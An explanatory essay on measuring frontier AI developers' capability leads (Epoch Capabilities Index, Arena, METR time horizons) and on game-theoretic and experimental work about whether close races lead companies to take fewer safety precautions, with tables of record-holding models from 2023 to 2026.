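# How large and how lasting are the capability leads of top AI developers, and do close races make releases less careful?

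## What a capability lead is and how it is measured

A large language model is a computer program that learns from large amounts of text and can then answer questions, write software and carry out longer tasks. The strongest are Anthropic's Claude, Google DeepMind's Gemini and OpenAI's GPT models, which power ChatGPT. xAI (Grok), Meta (Llama and later Muse) and several Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, have mostly been a little behind.

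New models come out every few weeks, and the lead changes often. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026 (Forlini, *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models*, 2026). Eight days later OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and said the model scored higher than Fable on a test of professional work (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, 2026).

A developer's capability lead is how far its best model is ahead of the best rival model, measured in points on some scale or in months. The frontier is the highest score any model has reached by a given date. The size of these leads matters for safety because, in some formal models of technology races, developers take more risk when their rivals are close. Testing that prediction requires measuring how close the rivals are.

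Capability leads are measured using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a known way of marking the answers. SWE-bench Verified consists of real software faults to repair, GPQA Diamond of graduate-level science questions, and FrontierMath of very hard mathematics problems. A single benchmark is a poor way to compare models over several years, because weak models all score near zero on a hard test and strong models all score near 100 per cent on an easy one. A benchmark is saturated when strong models all score near 100 per cent, and Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, finds that saturation tends to happen within one to three years. Developers also report results on different tests, so two models may have no benchmark in common.

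### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) proposed a way around both problems, which Epoch AI uses to give each model a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The method is similar to one used for school exams. If some pupils take both an easy exam and a hard one, an examiner can use their marks to work out how much harder the second exam is, and then compare pupils who took only the easy exam with pupils who took only the hard one.

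Each model gets one number, its capability. Each benchmark gets two: a difficulty, and a slope that reflects how widely its tasks vary in difficulty. The formula for the expected score of model *m* on benchmark *b* is

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ its slope. The function σ is the logistic curve, an S-shape that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty of the benchmark should score 50 per cent. A steep slope means that scores climb from near zero to near full marks over a narrow range of capability.

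The example below shows the effect using the paper's capability estimates for three OpenAI models. The two tests are invented, and both have a slope of 5.

| Model | Capability | Harder test (difficulty 2.5) | Easier test (difficulty 1.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 1% | 95% |
| o3 | 2.51 | 51% | 99.95% |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 68% | 99.97% |

GPT-5 and o3 differ by 17 percentage points on the harder test. The easier test does not distinguish between them, although it distinguishes both from GPT-4. Real data show a similar pattern. In a table from Epoch AI, two small versions of GPT-5 differ by about three ECI points and score 8 and 19 per cent on FrontierMath.

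In practice, capabilities are estimated from scores. Ho and colleagues took 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and had a computer adjust all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predicted scores were as close as possible to the real ones. The scores determine only relative positions, because adding the same amount to every capability and every difficulty changes no prediction. The scale therefore needs arbitrary fixed points, and Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. In the paper's units, those models scored 1.81 and 2.65, so one unit equals about 24 ECI points. A score of 150 is meaningful only relative to other scores, but a ten-point gap should, in theory, mean the same anywhere on the scale.

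There are decent reasons to trust the result. The formula doesn't include release dates or computing power, so the frontier's steady rise over time is a finding rather than an assumption. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the predictions account for about 81 per cent of the variation. Some of the data come from developers' own reports, which may be selective, but Epoch AI tries to offset this with its own tests and results from independent leaderboards. Google DeepMind, whose models the index ranks, paid for the original study and employs two of its five authors, but outsiders can check the work using the published code.

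### Arena ratings and time horizons

The Arena leaderboard, formerly LM Arena, ranks models by people's votes instead of test scores. A visitor types a request, two models answer it, and the visitor picks the better answer before seeing the models' names. The site uses a large number of these votes to compute an Arena rating for each model, on a scale like the Elo scale in chess. A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64 per cent of the time; with a ten-point lead, it should win about 51 per cent of the time. The rating reflects which answers users like on the questions they happen to ask. Visitors may prefer a fluent wrong answer to a plain correct one, few can check an advanced proof, and a short exchange reveals little about work that takes hours. The ECI does not use ratings of this kind because its formula requires scores from 0 to 1.

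METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do unaided, measures capability by the length of the tasks a model can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, largely in software, then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. That length is the model's time horizon. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a skilled person two hours, however long the model takes. Epoch AI takes the logarithm of the horizon to get a roughly straight trend, so a lead is best read as a ratio. The time horizon and the ECI agree fairly well. When the ECI began, five points on it corresponded to about one doubling of the horizon.

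The time horizon has limits as a way to compare leading developers. METR covers public models, but some results come well after release and some models get none, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The tasks have also become too easy. In January, METR raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026), but it reported the next month that even the larger set was nearly saturated (METR, 2026).

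### From points to months

A gap of five ECI points is easier to understand when converted to time, by dividing it by the rate at which the best score rises. Epoch AI estimates that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 a year afterwards, or about 1.25 a month. At the later rate, a five-point gap is about four months.

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April 2026. It scored 161.3 in a table from Epoch AI, and the best public model from any rival, Anthropic's week-old Claude Opus 4.7, scored 156.3. OpenAI's lead was 5.0 points, or four months.

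That figure is less certain than it looks, because the table's ranges for the two models overlap. GPT-5.5 Pro's is 158.4 to 170.3 and Opus 4.7's is 153.5 to 163.9. In a later edition, with data from 1 September, Epoch AI put the gap at 5.8 points, and the ranges no longer overlap. I would not take this to mean that we suddenly know more about the two models.

Part of the narrowing probably comes from a change in how Epoch AI computes the ranges. The scale fixes GPT-5's score at 150, but the earlier table still shows a range for it, while the later table does not.

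The size of the lead also depends on which product is compared. GPT-5.5 Pro is a more expensive variant that uses more computing power for each answer. The standard GPT-5.5, released the same day, scored 158.6. With that score, OpenAI's lead shrinks to 2.3 points, or less than two months.

A trend line gives a fuller picture of the gap by converting scores into dates. Epoch AI fitted a line to the record-setting models since September 2024, with a slope of 14 points a year. In that edition, Opus 4.7's score matches the line's value for early January 2026 and GPT-5.5 Pro's matches its value for early June, a gap of about five months. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro roughly six weeks ahead of the trend, while Anthropic released Opus 4.7 more than three months behind it, so most of the gap came from the weakness of Anthropic's best public model. Anthropic had a stronger model at the time, Claude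 Mythos Preview, which was among the leading models but was held back from the public.

How many months a lead in points is worth depends on the pace of progress. At the 2023 pace, five points would have been worth seven and a half months. The conversion also measures how long the frontier as a whole takes to advance that far, so it does not predict when a particular rival will catch up. Less than seven weeks after GPT-5.5 Pro came out, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which scored about the same.

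### Where the measurements fall short

Epoch AI fits all the scores together, so each new model or test result can shift the scores of older models. These shifts can change which of two nearly level models ranks higher. In June 2026, ProPakistani (2026) reported that Epoch AI had placed Claude Fable 5 one point above GPT-5.5 Pro. Claude Fable 5 was slightly below GPT-5.5 Pro in the table behind a page that Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced on 8 July, but was above it again by September.

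| Scores as of | GPT-5.5 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-June 2026 | 160 | 161 | Fable 5, by 1 |
| Early July 2026 | 161.29 | 161.00 | GPT-5.5 Pro, by 0.29 |
| 1 September 2026 | 161.71 | 162.48 | Fable 5, by 0.77 |

Each of these gaps is smaller than one month of progress, so the models are best treated as level. Even so, the number of times the lead changed hands differs from edition to edition. Time-horizon estimates also get revised. METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake in March, which lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20 per cent.

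Safeguards also make scores harder to interpret. Fable 5 refuses some requests that look dangerous, and a tester can count each refusal as a failure or pass the task to the older Claude Opus 4.8. According to the article *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Artificial Analysis found that the older model took over on roughly 8 per cent of the tasks in its composite index. A cautious design can therefore reduce a developer's measured lead or produce a score that partly reflects another model's performance.

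A single score also can't show that models have different strengths. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and several did worse on a benchmark that involves images, while Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. They call this weak evidence that the two companies train for different things. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026), which uses mostly developer-reported scores, found the five best coding models within 1.3 percentage points of one another on SWE-bench Verified but 9.1 points apart on scientific reasoning.

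The releases of November 2026 fit the same pattern. In figures from Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, Fable 5.2 beat Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on a coding benchmark, 69.9 to 61.2 per cent, but trailed it on a business-workflow benchmark, 51.4 to 53.9. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall on their benchmark of high-value work but judged it poor at software engineering. A high ECI also does not guarantee useful work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's office, and none, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard expected of an employee.

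Combining benchmarks reduces the problem of saturation but does not eliminate it. Once the best models have nearly full marks on most tests, their ranking depends on the few hard tests that remain. The newest of these have few high scores from which to estimate their difficulty, which Ho and colleagues think their method somewhat overestimates.

The most serious omission from public measurements is models that nobody outside the company can use. Epoch AI's July table lists an unreleased mathematics system from Google DeepMind without a score. Claude Mythos 5, the less restricted counterpart of Fable 5, was not public either, so independent testers could not evaluate it. Companies measure such models privately. An online summary titled *Epoch AI* describes an internal version of the ECI at Anthropic that uses hundreds of benchmarks, most of them secret, and produces scores that are not directly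 comparable with the public ones. When executives decide on a release, they know their own unreleased models but have to guess at those of other companies. The public index measures only the gap between products already on sale.

The index also dates a model by its release rather than by the end of its training. At the recent pace of the frontier, each extra month of safety testing reduces a developer's measured lead by about 1.25 points, because rivals keep improving in the meantime. A company that finishes a model five points ahead and tests it for four months may appear to have no lead at release. Measured leads will therefore tend to be smaller than the real ones for careful releases, which makes it harder to find the pattern that race models predict, in which developers take the least care when gaps are smallest.

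## What race models predict when rivals are close

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the simplest model behind that prediction. Several teams compete to build the first truly powerful AI, and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions.

### How a small lead limits the leader's safety

Each team has a fixed capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds its AI first. That AI works with probability equal to the winner's *s*, and otherwise causes a disaster.

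Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity, or how much it minds the rival winning. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, both capabilities are public, and the leader is ahead by Δ. The leader would like to take every precaution, but each one lowers its score and makes it easier to overtake. To win, the second team needs a safety level just below *s* − Δ, where *s* is the leader's level. Winning that way is worth about *s* − Δ. If the second team lets the leader win instead, it gets 1 − *e* with probability *s*. Overtaking therefore pays only if

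$$s - \Delta > s(1-e), \quad\text{which simplifies to}\quad s > \frac{\Delta}{e}.$$

The leader can raise its safety level to Δ/*e*, its lead divided by enmity, without giving the second team a reason to overtake. A lower level would only add danger, so the leader chooses Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1.

Suppose enmity is 0.5 and the lead is 0.1. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the second team could win with a level just under 0.4. Winning would be worth almost 0.4 to the second team, compared with 0.25 for letting the leader win, so it would overtake. If the leader chose 0.2, the second team would get at most 0.1 either way, so it would gain nothing by overtaking.

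| Lead | Leader's safety, enmity 0.5 | Chance of disaster | Leader's safety, enmity 1 | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 80% | 0.1 | 90% |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.25 | 75% |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 20% | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 0.5 | 50% |

In the model, when the leading team has no lead at all, it takes no precautions and disaster is certain. That result shouldn't be taken literally, but the direction is clear, with a smaller lead making the leader less careful. The second team never builds anything, and the leader cuts precautions only because that team could overtake it.

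The model's units are harder to apply to real companies. Capability and safety share a scale, so a lead of 0.1 is a tenth of what a team could gain by dropping every precaution. Nobody knows how many ECI points that is. If safety work slows a developer very little, even a small lead in ECI points could be a large one in the model.

Adding teams also makes races closer. Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random from 0 to a maximum, µ, so the average gap between the top two of *n* teams is µ/(*n* + 1). With µ = 1 and an enmity of 0.5, their formula gives a 42 per cent chance of disaster for two teams and 67 per cent for five.

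### Why knowing more can be dangerous

The model has a stranger result, which concerns what the teams know. Armstrong and colleagues solve it for teams that know nobody's capability (not even their own), teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. For two teams, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Setting | No capabilities known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
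|---|---|---|---|
| µ = 1, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| µ = 2, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

In the top row, a team that knows nothing can cut its safety by a small amount, say 0.01, and raise its chance of winning by 0.01. Winning is worth at most 0.5 more to it than losing, so the higher chance of winning adds at most 0.005 to its expected payoff. But it would have won half the time anyway, and those wins are now riskier, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.005. Cutting safety therefore brings no net gain, so both teams take every precaution.

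Once the capabilities are public, the leader knows the size of its lead. In three races out of four, the lead is below 0.5 and the leader has to cut its safety. In the remaining quarter, the leader doesn't have to cut safety, but it was already taking every precaution, so no improvement there can offset the cuts in the other races.

Armstrong and colleagues' formulas don't quite support their conclusion that danger increases the more teams know. In the top row, teams that already know their own capability become safer when they also learn their rival's. A team that knows only that it is weak will take big risks, even if full disclosure would have shown it a comfortable lead over a still weaker rival. But disclosure increases the danger where enmity is high and capability matters more, as in the bottom row.

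Real AI companies have to guess at their rivals' unreleased models, so they belong somewhere between the last two columns. In the race model, neither of those two cases is always safer than the other.

### When the laggard is the dangerous one

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race in which the second team can also act, whereas in the 2013 model it is only a threat. Two states race to be the first to use a powerful technology, and each has a knowledge level from 1 to 3 that may rise over time. At level 3 the technology is perfectly safe. In each period a state can deploy the strongest version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait.

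When one state is at level 2 and the other is at level 1, a laggard that deploys the level-1 version is at the limit of its knowledge. If it catches up, so that both states are at level 2, it can deploy something just as capable with a level of knowledge to spare. In one of the paper's numerical examples, this cuts the chance of causing a disaster from 11 per cent to 1 per cent, so the laggard could compete at much lower risk.

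Whether the laggard gambles depends on enmity multiplied by the effectiveness of its level-1 technology. If this product is high, the laggard deploys at once, and the gap is more dangerous than the tie. If it is moderate, the laggard waits until it has caught up, so the tie is more dangerous. If it is very low, both states wait for the safe version. The leader may also hurry to win before a reckless laggard causes a disaster that would hurt them both.

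In the model, a close race is safer than an uneven one if the rivalry is bitter and the laggard is capable. Otherwise, the uneven race is safer. I find the mechanism plausible for AI companies too, since a company that is behind may release its best system before understanding it. But this is a draft paper about states, and its model has only three levels of knowledge, so it can't distinguish a one-month lead from a six-month lead. Stafford and colleagues also analyse only the lowest-risk outcome where the model has several.

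### When rivals can respond to each other

Companies release AI models repeatedly and can change course when a rival does. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) build a race model around this in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. They wrote it after Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September 2026 for developers to slow down and give safety work time to catch up.

In one race model, two firms each choose how fast to advance their capability, from 0 to 1, at every moment. Safety knowledge advances at its own fixed speed, *g*. While the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety knowledge, a disaster can strike at any time and end both firms' profits. Each firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's.

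The outcome depends on the effective hazard, which summarizes how likely disaster is per unit of time if the firms race. Racing means always going at full speed. Pacing means, roughly, that firms that are level slow down to match the speed at which safety knowledge grows.

| Effective hazard | What can last |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Racing only |
| Between the two limits | Racing or pacing |
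| Above (1 − *g*)α | Pacing only |

The limits reflect how much profit growth a firm loses by slowing down. A firm that slows down alone loses α for each unit of speed it gives up. If both slow down, each loses only α − β, because it is spared the harm from its rival's progress. This difference leaves a middle range where each firm will hold back if the other does.

One of the paper's examples has α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, so the limits are 0.5 and 1, and the effective hazard is 0.9. Both firms would do better under pacing. But a leader whose rival never slows down earns 0.3448 by racing and 0.3396 by holding back until the rival catches up and then racing. That difference of about 1.5 per cent is enough to keep the race going.

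Closeness has a different effect in this race model than in the 2013 one. Under pacing, a firm that is behind goes at full speed, and the leader may stop and wait for it. Once the two are level, both hold back if they are not too far ahead of safety knowledge. The trailing firm's speed is harmless in itself because risk depends only on the most capable AI model. For the same reason, this race model can't produce the reckless laggards that worry Stafford and colleagues.

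Fudenberg and Koh also consider the case where a firm's capability stays hidden for a fixed lag, until it deploys a model. A firm that secretly goes at full speed can then build a lead of (1 − *g*) times the lag before its rival notices. When the hazard is too low for pacing, shortening the lag doesn't help. When the hazard is in the middle range, pacing generally survives only if the lag is short enough. When the hazard is above the upper limit, pacing survives any lag.

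Armstrong and colleagues find that publicity can be harmful, while Fudenberg and Koh find that it helps. Both can be right because their models differ. In Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 model, teams choose their level of safety once, so learning that a rival is close can only change that choice. In Fudenberg and Koh's 2026 model, a firm that sees its rival speed up can speed up in response, and the prospect of this keeps both firms slow. AI companies' repeated releases look more like the 2026 model, but companies would have to be able to detect a rival speeding up, and there are more of them than the two firms in the model.

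### More rivals, and something to win

The number of developers matters independently of the gaps between them. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. Each firm divides scarce resources between safety and speed, which improves its chance of being first. In the model, splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed and raises the risk of catastrophe if AGI arrives. Above a critical number of competitors, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

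*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates the reasons for racing. In its model, three identical labs go through a takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making its models stronger. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three, but a lab that arrives earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize.

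A lab will accept another month of delay if the danger it avoids is above a certain hurdle. With *N* labs the hurdle is

$$N r + \kappa (N-1)\pi,$$

where *r* is the monthly discount rate (0.25 per cent), κ is how strongly an early arrival improves the odds of winning (0.075 per month), and π is the prize's share of the industry's final value (a half). For three labs this comes to about 8.3 per cent a month. Impatience accounts for 0.25 points, and another 0.5 comes from each lab counting only a third of the danger it creates. The prize accounts for the other 7.5. Under a common rule that sets one pace for everyone, the hurdle is just 0.25 per cent, because some lab will win the prize whatever the pace.

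| Arrangement | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 18 months | 75% |
| Separate labs, prize unaffected by speed | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 69 months | 6% |

The 18 months and the 75 per cent are assumptions. Gan takes both from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets κ so that racing labs behave that way. The other rows follow from the model, but they depend heavily on these inputs. The share of the extra risk from racing that is attributed to the prize also depends on the order of the calculation. Removing the prize first closes 91 per cent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, but if Gan first makes each lab count all the danger it creates, the prize accounts for only 39 per cent.

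Gan also considers labs that publish every capability finding immediately, so that all work from one shared frontier. No lab can get ahead, and each lab's research affects everyone's risk equally. The labs then slow to the pace the common rule would set, though nobody imposes it. Real open releases are late and incomplete, so they would not have this effect.

All the labs in the table are exactly level, and so are the labs that share a frontier, so closeness can't explain why some of them race and others don't. A lab races if it can get ahead and would win something by doing so.

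This also helps explain the 2013 result. Enmity in that model is how much worse off a team is if a rival wins than if it wins itself, so it amounts to the size of the prize. At zero enmity the leader takes every precaution however small its lead, so a small lead is dangerous only if the teams care who wins.

### Three hypotheses

People often run these ideas together under the word "race", but they make different predictions about who will be careless.

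| Hypothesis | Who cuts corners | What happens when a laggard catches up |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness raises risk | The leader, if its lead is small | The leader becomes less careful |
| Being behind raises risk | The laggard, if it still has a chance | The former laggard becomes more careful |
| A winnable prize raises risk | Every developer that could win | Little changes |

Gan's formula supports the last row, since it suggests that a lab relaxes only a little once it is well ahead. When the three labs are level, the prize adds about 2.5 per cent to the value of arriving a month earlier. For a lab on course to arrive a year before two level rivals, it adds 2.1 per cent, and for each of those rivals 2.3 per cent. The leader has more to protect, but its chance of the prize is still only 55 per cent. A four-month lead, about the size of OpenAI's in April 2026, would raise a lab's chance of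 the prize from 33 to 40 per cent. If the prize hypothesis is right, leads of this size should barely affect a developer's incentive to hurry.

More than one of the hypotheses can be true, and some cases fit all of them. For example, a company that is slightly behind and rushes out a model to win a large market does little to distinguish them. It is more useful to look at laggards that take their time and at leaders that hurry despite a long lead, which is evidence against closeness as the cause. The best test would be a developer whose position changed while the commercial stakes stayed about the same. A few releases from 2023 to 2026 nearly meet that condition.

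All of these models also assume that taking more care slows a company down. They don't cover precautions that cause no delay, such as publishing a document the company has already written.

### An experiment with people

The models describe what rational players would do. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a small version of the race. They recruited 471 people online and put them in pairs, each person playing a company. In every round, each player chose Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The game lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last.

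The player who had gone further won 100 points, or half of that in a tie. Each round earned a player at most 2.4 points, so most of the points came from winning. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. With a maximum of 90 per cent, a winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time had a 45 per cent chance of losing everything. Players could see each other's choices, progress and accumulated risk.

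Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main hypotheses before collecting data, and the results supported none of them. People chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent as when it was 60 per cent. Their appetite for risk, measured in an earlier task, didn't predict their choices either. The researchers later added a 10 per cent group, which did differ from the others, but the paper is inconsistent about the direction. The higher-risk groups chose Unsafe more often according to a figure caption, but less often according to the regressions.

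The finding in the title comes from an exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 people. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step of lead was associated with about a quarter lower odds of choosing Unsafe, so players who were behind were more likely to choose it. This fits the hypothesis that being behind raises risk, but the evidence is thin. The result is only just significant (p = 0.048), and it loses significance (p = 0.113) if the analysis leaves out what each player did in the first round. For players who had last chosen Unsafe while their opponent chose Safe, a bigger lead was instead associated with more Unsafe choices. A simpler analysis, which assumes that position affects everyone equally, gives an estimate slightly against the hypothesis.

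Another problem is that Unsafe choices move a player forward, so habitually reckless players tend to end up ahead. This could hide a real effect of falling behind or create a false one, depending on what the analysis controls for. Only an experiment that put players ahead or behind at random could settle whether falling behind has an effect.

The analysis can't test the closeness hypothesis, because it measures who is ahead and by how much, not how small the gap is regardless of who leads. It also can't test the prize hypothesis, because every pair competed for the same 100 points.

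Choosing Unsafe was more strongly associated with the opponent's previous choice. In the analysis that produced the result on falling behind, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 80 per cent higher after the opponent had chosen Unsafe. In the type of analysis that Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered, the increase was only about a third and was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.057). If the association is real, people partly copy their rival's level of care, much as each firm in Fudenberg and Koh's model holds back only while the other does. A company might then hurry a release because a rival had hurried one, whatever the gap between their models.

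## How long leads have lasted since 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, and almost a year passed before any model scored higher on the ECI. Epoch AI found in July 2026 that the longest lead since then, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months. It counted 17 leading models between February 2024 and June 2026, which led for a median of about seven weeks.

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* presents these figures as a sign that competition has become much fiercer. They are weaker evidence of that than they look, because a model also loses the top spot when its own developer releases a better one. Race models describe competition between companies, so the relevant measure is how long each developer has been ahead of its rivals.

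### The record holders

The table lists each model that beat all earlier ones, with scores from Epoch AI's July 2026 edition. Days at the top run until the next record. Catch-up time runs until a rival company releases a model that scores at least as high, so the developer's own later models don't count.

| Model | Developer | Reached the top | ECI | Days at the top | Catch-up time (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
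| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 14 Mar 2023 | 125.8 | 352 | 352 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | 29 Feb 2024 | 125.8–127.6 | 40 | 40 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | OpenAI | 9 Apr 2024 | 127.6 | 34 | 72 |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 13 May 2024 | 127.6–130.0 | 38 | 38 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 20 Jun 2024 | 130.0 | 84 | 84 |
| o1-mini | OpenAI | 12 Sep 2024 | 136.6 | 96 | 130 |
| o1 | OpenAI | 17 Dec 2024 | 142.7 | 98 | 98 |
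| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google DeepMind | 25 Mar 2025 | 144.9 | 22 | 22 |
| o3 | OpenAI | 16 Apr 2025 | 147.1 | 55 | 84 |
| o3-pro | OpenAI | 10 Jun 2025 | 147.1–150.0 | 58 | 161 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 7 Aug 2025 | 150.0 | 61 | 103 |
| GPT-5 Pro | OpenAI | 7 Oct 2025 | 150.5 | 42 | 42 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google DeepMind | 18 Nov 2025 | 153.4 | 23 | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 11 Dec 2025 | 154.7 | 56 | 56 |
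| GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 5 Feb 2026 | 155.9 | 28 | 70 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 5 Mar 2026 | 157.9 | 49 | 84 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 23 Apr 2026 | 161.3 | 47, to 9 June | 47 or more |

Three of the scores are ranges inferred from the neighbouring rows, since a record has to be higher than the one before it and lower than the one after.

The durations match the six that Epoch AI publishes, which are the six longest. Epoch AI's list also helps to confirm the early rows. If GPT-4 Turbo had not beaten Claude 3 Opus in April 2024, Claude 3 Opus would have stayed on top for 74 days, until GPT-4o came out in May. That would have put it fifth on Epoch AI's list, but it isn't there. The median of the 15 completed stays on top after GPT-4 is 49 days.

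The table differs from Epoch AI's results only in the number of leaders. It has 16 models after GPT-4, while Epoch AI counted 17 leaders. Epoch AI may have included GPT-4 itself or Claude Fable 5, which came out on 9 June 2026 and ranks above GPT-5.5 Pro in some editions.

Catch-up times are longer than stays at the top, with a median of 72 days for the same 15 models. The two measures differ widely for o3-pro, which led for 58 days but went unmatched by any rival for 161 days.

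The median stay at the top fell from 62 days for records set in 2024 to 49 days for those set since. The median catch-up time changed less, from 78 days to 70. With six models in the first group and nine in the second, a change of eight days means very little. GPT-4's year at the top was exceptional, but since then there has been no clear sign that rivals are catching up faster.

### Counting by developer

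Joining up consecutive models from the same company reduces the 17 stays in the table to nine.

| Developer in the lead | From | To | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 14 Mar 2023 | 29 Feb 2024 | 352 |
| Anthropic | 29 Feb 2024 | 9 Apr 2024 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 9 Apr 2024 | 20 Jun 2024 | 72 |
| Anthropic | 20 Jun 2024 | 12 Sep 2024 | 84 |
| OpenAI | 12 Sep 2024 | 25 Mar 2025 | 194 |
| Google DeepMind | 25 Mar 2025 | 16 Apr 2025 | 22 |
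| OpenAI | 16 Apr 2025 | 18 Nov 2025 | 216 |
| Google DeepMind | 18 Nov 2025 | 11 Dec 2025 | 23 |
| OpenAI | 11 Dec 2025 | 9 Jun 2026 | 180 |

OpenAI held the top score for 1,014 of the 1,183 days (86 per cent), in five periods of 352, 72, 194, 216 and 180 days. Anthropic held it for 124 days (10 per cent) and Google DeepMind for 45 (4 per cent). GPT-4's 352-day run accounts for some of OpenAI's share, but even counting from the day GPT-4 lost the lead, OpenAI held the top score for 662 of 831 days (80 per cent).

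In eight of the 16 changes of leading model, one OpenAI model overtook another. No other developer overtook its own model. Counting leads by model rather than by developer splits OpenAI's 216-day lead in 2025 into four leads, none longer than 61 days.

The count stops on 9 June 2026 because the editions of the index disagree about who led next. If Claude Fable 5 took the lead that day, it was the first Anthropic model to lead since Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as ProPakistani reported at the time. Anthropic had lost the lead almost 21 months earlier.

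### How far the 86 per cent can move

Epoch AI counts any increase in the best score, however small, as a change of leader. It acknowledges that some changes fall within the margin of error, and that several leads would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant changes. Its revisions to scores can also be larger than the leader's margin.

The clearest case is Google DeepMind's second lead. In the July table, GPT-5.2 Pro ended it by beating Gemini 3 Pro by 1.3 points. But in an older Epoch AI edition, whose newest models date from December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0, while GPT-5.2 and its Pro variant shared a score of 152.0. On those figures, Google DeepMind would have kept the lead until February.

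The top models were also close in February 2026. OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex on the same day as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and their scores differ by only 0.3 points. Two weeks later Google DeepMind released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scores 155.1 in the July table, below GPT-5.3 Codex. Its score was 156.6 in an Epoch AI analysis with data to late May, which would have put it ahead.

OpenAI's lead also depends on its Pro variants. In the May data, xAI's Grok 4 scored slightly above o3, so Grok 4 would have led for 29 days in the summer of 2025 if o3-pro were excluded. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored above the standard GPT-5.4, so it would have led for 63 days in 2026 if OpenAI's Pro variants were excluded.

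The uncertainty in GPT-4's score is large enough that OpenAI's first lead may have lasted longer. The score has a range of 121.4 to 133.4, and the score of Claude 3 Opus falls well inside it. If Claude 3 Opus was never really ahead, OpenAI led without a break until June 2024.

| Assumption | Change in OpenAI's days | OpenAI's share |
|---|---|---|
| July 2026 table as published | none | 86% |
| Claude 3 Opus never passed GPT-4 | +40 | 89% |
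| Gemini 3.1 Pro was ahead of GPT-5.3 Codex | −14 | 85% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 was ahead of GPT-5.3 Codex | −28 | 83% |
| Gemini 3 Pro was ahead of GPT-5.2 Pro | −56 | 81% |
| Pro variants excluded, May data | −92 | 78% |
| All four assumptions that reduce the share | −162 | 72% |

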